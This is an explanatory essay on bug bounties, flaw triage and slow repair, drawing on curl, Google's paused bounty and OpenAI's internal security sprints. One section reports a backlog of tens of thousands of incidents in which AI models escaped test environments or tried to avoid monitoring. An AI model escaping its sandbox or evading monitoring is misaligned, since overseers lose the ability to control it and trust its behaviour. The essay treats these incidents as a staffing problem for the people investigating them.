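Suppose an engineer reports that an internal tool lets contractors read model weights. Reviewers confirm the flaw the same day, but the tool's author has left the company, and two weeks pass before another team agrees to fix it. That team writes a fix in an afternoon, installs it on 90 of 100 servers and closes the report. Contractors can still read the weights through the other ten, although the company's records list the flaw as fixed.

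Even a modest excess of reports causes long waits. If reviewers can check 40 reports a week and receive 38, they keep up. If a new reward raises the number to 50, the backlog grows by ten a week and reaches 520 after a year, which is 13 weeks' work. An engineer who reported a flaw one day sooner because of the reward could then wait three months for anyone to read it. Reviewing urgent reports first helps, but someone has to look at every report to decide which are urgent.

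### Does finding flaws make software safer?

Long before AI tools could find flaws, security researchers disagreed about whether finding and fixing them made software safer. Eric Rescorla (2005) examined public vulnerability records in *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea?* and found no clear sign that the supply of flaws ran down as people fixed them. The size of that supply matters because fixing 50 flaws leaves an attacker far fewer ways into a program that has 60, but almost as many as before into one that has 1,000.

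Rescorla also pointed out that publishing a fix shows attackers where the flaw is, and that many customers install fixes late or never. If attackers would probably not have found the flaw themselves, finding and publishing it could do more harm than good.

Ozment and Schechter (2006) tested the first doubt in *Milk or Wine*, a study of OpenBSD, an operating system known for its developers' attention to security. They followed 15 versions over seven and a half years. Of the vulnerabilities reported, 62% were already in the code at the start. Reports of these old flaws became significantly less frequent, which suggests that the supply of flaws does run down. It ran down slowly, though, since the old flaws had a median lifetime of at least 2.6 years. Few projects are as careful as OpenBSD, and a company that adds code quickly may create flaws as fast as it removes them.

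The second doubt depends on how often two parties find the same flaw. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a RAND study of more than 200 secretly held attack tools, Ablon and Bogart (2017) estimated that outsiders find about 6% of the underlying flaws within a year. In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) put the figure at 15 to 20% for flaws reported in widely used software such as browsers. The gap is not surprising, because owners of secret attack tools keep the ones whose flaws nobody else has found.

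AI has probably made such overlaps more common, because defenders and attackers can run similar models on the same code. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* describes two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language behind many websites. The security firm Calif found one with an OpenAI model, and another firm, Wiz, independently found both. This is only one case, but if two defenders can find the same flaw within a short time, an attacker might too.

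OpenAI and its partners spent two months helping the people who maintain PHP's code prepare fixes and protections before the announcement. *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (Zorz, 2026) reports that OpenAI based a five-stage plan on this experience, in which maintainers decide who learns of a flaw first. Such planning reduces the harm that worried Rescorla but doesn't remove it, because some websites will always update late.

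Publication is much less risky for an AI developer when the flaw is in its own internal systems, because it can repair its servers without announcing anything or waiting for customers to install a fix. But the doubt about the supply of flaws applies fully, because its engineers constantly change those systems and can introduce more.

### Why curl stopped paying

The open-source project curl shows how AI can add to the work of reviewing vulnerability reports. A small team maintains curl, a free data-transfer tool with billions of installations. For years the team paid outsiders for vulnerability reports. During 2025 it received many AI-written reports that looked professional but described flaws that did not exist. The share of reports that the team could confirm fell from over 15% to under 5%, according to *curl возобновляет приём отчётов об уязвимостях после месячного перерыва* (2026), so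 reviewers had to check at least 20 reports for each real flaw, up from about seven.

The project's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, ended the payments on 1 February 2026. The reports soon came back, but Stenberg (2026) explained in *ignore the slop* that invented flaws had practically disappeared since the spring. The project had received hundreds of reports within a few months. All had been produced with some help from AI, and they were typically accurate.

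Good reports proved harder to deal with than bad ones. Stenberg (2026) wrote in the slides for a talk, *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, that assessing each issue takes hours to days, while the fix is usually quick. Different people run the same tools and report the same flaws. Many reports also describe real mistakes that could never hurt a user, such as one that appears only with a combination of settings nobody would choose.

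The curl team accepted no reports in July 2026 so that its members could rest. In October it went further, as Stenberg (2026) announced in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*. People now have to report low- and medium-severity flaws on a public page, where anyone can help assess and fix them. Over 90% of submissions in recent years had fallen below high severity. Stenberg acknowledged that attackers would have slightly longer to exploit the minor flaws, but saw no way to avoid this.

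Lack of payment evidently no longer limited discovery at curl. However, better AI models arrived around the time the payments ended, so the policy change may have had little to do with the better reports. Finders could also still earn public credit for discovering a flaw in famous software.

### Google's pause

Google had the opposite experience with report quality. When it stopped accepting product reports in its open-source bounty on 1 October 2026, it said the "vast majority" of automated submissions were invalid. *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports* (Poireault, 2026) states that the programme had paid between $100 and $31,337 per flaw. Google still accepts reports about its software supply chain, the process it uses to build and distribute code. Markovic reported that Google promised an update on the paused part in early 2027.

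Google had already tried a milder remedy, which evidently was not enough. Keverenge (2026) reported in *Google praised AI for finding bugs* that in March the company began demanding stronger proof for some reports and dropped rewards for some less important flaws.

Google and Stenberg may partly be describing the same reports in different words. Stenberg does not count a report as slop if it describes a real but harmless mistake, whereas Google complained in March about real mistakes in code that no attacker could reach.

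Google's rewards may explain some of the rest. Suppose an AI agent can write a report for $1 and a valid report earns $500. Submitting reports is profitable as long as more than one in 500 is valid. At that rate, if each report takes a reviewer an hour at $80 an hour, the company spends $40,000 on reviews to find one flaw worth a $500 reward. Curl no longer offered money, so people had less reason to send it guesses. Nobody has tested this explanation, and Google's projects differ from curl in many other ways.

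### Found but not fixed

OpenAI's work with open-source projects shows how far repair can lag behind discovery. In an early account, OpenAI said engineers from the security firm Trail of Bits had identified hundreds of issues and merged dozens of patches while working on 19 projects. By June 2026, OpenAI was saying that its models found flaws faster than defenders could fix them, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI expands Daybreak with Patch the Planet and full GPT-5.5-Cyber release* (2026). OpenAI sells tools for both finding and fixing flaws, so it benefits if customers worry about the gap, but Stenberg's complaints support the claim.

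Repair can take longer than discovery even when AI does both. In *The Defender's Window*, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described asking an AI agent to check his personal website. The agent found 13 issues in about 15 minutes and took about an hour to fix them. The website was simple and had one owner who could approve every change. A company's engineers also have to make sure that a fix doesn't break anything their colleagues rely on.

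### What 1,000 reports achieve

Attackers probably never use most flaws, so even fixing many of them may prevent few attacks.

Suppose a company receives 1,000 reports, and reviewers confirm that 200 of them describe real, new flaws. Engineers have time to repair 120 of these flaws before attackers could use them. If attackers would otherwise have used 1.4% of the flaws, the repairs stop attackers from using about 1.7 of them. The table shows what happens when the company changes one or two things, assuming that reviewers can still check every report.

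| Change | Valid flaws | Repaired in time | Repaired flaws that attackers would have used |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 120 | 1.7 |
| Twice as many reports | 400 | 120 | 1.7 |
| Enough engineers to repair every valid flaw | 200 | 200 | 2.8 |
| Perfect ranking of the most dangerous flaws | 200 | 120 | 2.8 |
| Twice as many reports and perfect ranking | 400 | 120 | 5.6 |

Doubling the number of reports doubles the benefit if reviewers can pick out the dangerous flaws, but achieves nothing if engineers are already fully occupied and choose which flaws to repair at random. Although no reviewer ranks flaws perfectly, a reward for reporting is clearly more useful at a company with good triage.

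The danger can also grow while the share of flaws that attackers use stays at 1.4%. If people and AI tools found twice as many flaws next year, attackers would use twice as many at that rate.

The share of flaws that attackers would use in an AI developer's own systems could be very different from any average based on public records. Those records cover software that many organisations use, and flaws in a company's internal tools will normally never appear in them. Fewer people can reach such flaws, which makes an attack less likely. But those who try may be working for a state that wants the model weights, and their successes are the least likely to become public. If attackers would use 10% of the flaws on servers that hold weights, the 120 repairs would fix 12 flaws that attackers would have used, rather than 1.7. A developer could roughly estimate its own share by hiring testers to attack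 its systems and counting how many of the known, unrepaired flaws they use.

### OpenAI's security sprints

The most detailed published account of an AI developer's staff repairing its own systems is OpenAI's *The defender’s window is closing*. It describes a recent security sprint that took priority over everything except critical business operations. More than 250 people worked across over 100 service areas, while AI agents checked reports and wrote all the patches. A quarter of the company's product engineers took part, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Details Security Sprint as Reuters Reports Earlier Staff Warnings* (2026).

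| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Urgent or high-priority issues closed on the first day | 53 |
| Findings that duplicated another finding | 37% |
| Assignments that the chosen owner accepted | 90.6% |
| Findings that agents reproduced on a running system | 19.5% |
| False positives remaining after that test | 0.81% |
| Fixes that engineers had to reverse | 0.53% |

The duplicates alone would have wasted more than a third of the reviewers' effort, and OpenAI stopped sending findings to teams until its agents became better at merging duplicates. Reproducing each flaw on a running copy of the system effectively filtered out false reports, but it may also have excluded some real flaws, because missing software sometimes prevented a test from running properly. OpenAI did not publish the total number of findings, so the percentages give little idea of how many flaws it repaired.

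The sprint's follow-up checks also found that some patches engineers had approved were not yet running on OpenAI's machines. OpenAI's *Defense Factory*, a later version of the account, warns that findings marked as complete had not necessarily been independently verified as fixed. The count of 53 issues closed on the first day is therefore a measure of activity, like the milestones that Microsoft's directors rewarded.

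Despite these gaps, the sprint is more relevant to AI developers than most research on bounties, because it involved a developer's own engineers and systems. OpenAI ordered the engineers to put other work aside and work on security, much as Microsoft did in 2002. OpenAI's account mentions no payment for individual flaws and does not show that break-ins became less common. In November, OpenAI announced plans for another sprint, in which researchers from an outside company, Cathedral, will test its defences.

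A day later, a Reuters investigation suggested that some warnings had come much earlier. According to EconoTimes's summary, five people familiar with OpenAI's practices said employees had raised security concerns with senior leaders and the board before ChatGPT launched in late 2022. They also said nobody regularly reviewed the security of the internal environments used to test models. OpenAI replied that it restricts access to sensitive work and now reviews its internal tools regularly.

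Nothing public links these warnings to the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026. But if the employees' account is right, OpenAI's leaders had early reports of weak security, and a reward for reporting would have added little. The sources said extra controls would take engineers' time and slow other work, which is a familiar obstacle.

### Incidents waiting for investigation

AI developers also have a backlog of model behaviour to investigate. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* in September that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands of incidents in which models had done something problematic, such as escaping a test environment or trying to avoid monitoring. This backlog differs from a list of software flaws because many of the incidents happened in tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, some attempts failed, and most incidents were not known to have caused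 harm outside the companies.

The backlog still competes for people with similar skills. Assessing 30,000 incidents at half an hour each would occupy about eight people for a year. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company's review had "not been as fast as we would have liked". An employee who notices strange behaviour in a model during such a review may wait a long time for an answer, and may not bother to report the next case.

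### Filtering reports and paying for repairs

One way to discourage weak reports is to require a deposit, which the finder gets back if the report is valid. In the earlier example, where a report costs $1 to write and a valid one earns $500, a finder breaks even if one report in 500 is valid. A $20 deposit would raise that to about one in 25. The deposit would cost a careful researcher little. Stenberg considered a refundable fee for curl in 2025, but thought it too hostile for an open project. A deposit would be absurd inside a company, because engineers would have to risk their own money to warn their employer.

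Platforms such as HackerOne let companies limit reports from people with a poor record. This protects reviewers but may shut out talented newcomers, who supplied some of Google's most valuable reports after its 2024 reward increase. An AI developer should not apply such a limit to staff, because a junior engineer with two mistaken reports may still be the only person who knows about a stray copy of model weights.

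Requiring proof works better if the company can check it automatically. Stenberg noted that AI tools now often produce good demonstrations of a flaw, so requiring one no longer burdens honest finders much. A demonstration proves that something goes wrong, but reviewers still have to decide whether the problem matters.

Rass and Pinzger proposed paying developers only after a flaw is repaired. Paying finders on the same condition gives them a reason to explain the flaw clearly and help fix it. Google has a variation on this: it directs researchers to its Patch Rewards Program, which pays for security improvements to its open-source projects.

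Rewards for patches help most where writing the fix is the slow part. At curl, the slow part is deciding whether the flaw is real and serious, and a reviewer has to do that even when the report includes a patch. AI can also write patches with little effort, so a generous patch reward could shift the flood of submissions from reports to patches.

OpenAI considers repair the bottleneck, yet Pogorelec reported that it has raised its top bounty to $172,000, including bonuses. The higher bounty is consistent with that view if it attracts a few reports of critical flaws that OpenAI's own agents miss, but not if it mainly brings in more minor findings.

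### What to reward staff for

An internal bounty for each valid report could now pay mostly for flaws found by AI agents. An engineer could run an agent overnight, find 40 real but minor flaws and claim $500 for each. A colleague who spent that week repairing the three most dangerous flaws would earn nothing extra. Brockman called producing more findings that need human checking an "anti-goal" for OpenAI. Google already uses its own agents to find flaws, and one has found more than 500 in its web applications, according to Keverenge.

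The security team should therefore run the agents itself and save rewards for flaws the agents miss. Such flaws are getting harder to define. OpenAI's models already look for accounts with too much access, and an agent with a complete list of servers might find a stray copy of the weights. The agent would not find a copy on a laptop missing from the list, and it may have no record that a contractor's project ended last month. A company could pay only for flaws that its own scans had not found within, say, a week of the report.

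Skill at judging reported flaws is now scarcer than skill at finding them. Stenberg wrote that AI tools are still bad at telling a harmless bug from a vulnerability and at rating severity, but that human reporters are too. Engineers who know what a server holds can make these judgements well, but paying them for each report they close would encourage them to dismiss real flaws. A company could instead reward them for accuracy, measured by having a second reviewer recheck 50 randomly chosen decisions each quarter.

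Repairs need a similar check. A developer could pay a team's bonus only after someone outside the team has tested the fix on every affected machine. In the earlier example, the team that fixed 90 of 100 servers would get nothing until it had fixed the other ten. Managers have to give teams time for this. In its playbook, OpenAI tells leaders to pause less important work, fund the repairs and require evidence that fixes work.

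Prevention is still the hardest to reward. An engineer who replaces permanent passwords with ones that expire after an hour makes many future leaks much less dangerous, but has no flaw to report. Cheap automated searches may help. If the same agent searches every team's new code each week with the same effort, the number of flaws it finds per change depends much less on who is willing to report. A developer could then reward teams whose code contains fewer flaws, as the Klagenfurt experiment tried to do with simpler scanners. It would have to use the same version of the agent throughout each comparison, because a better model would find more flaws even if the code were no worse.
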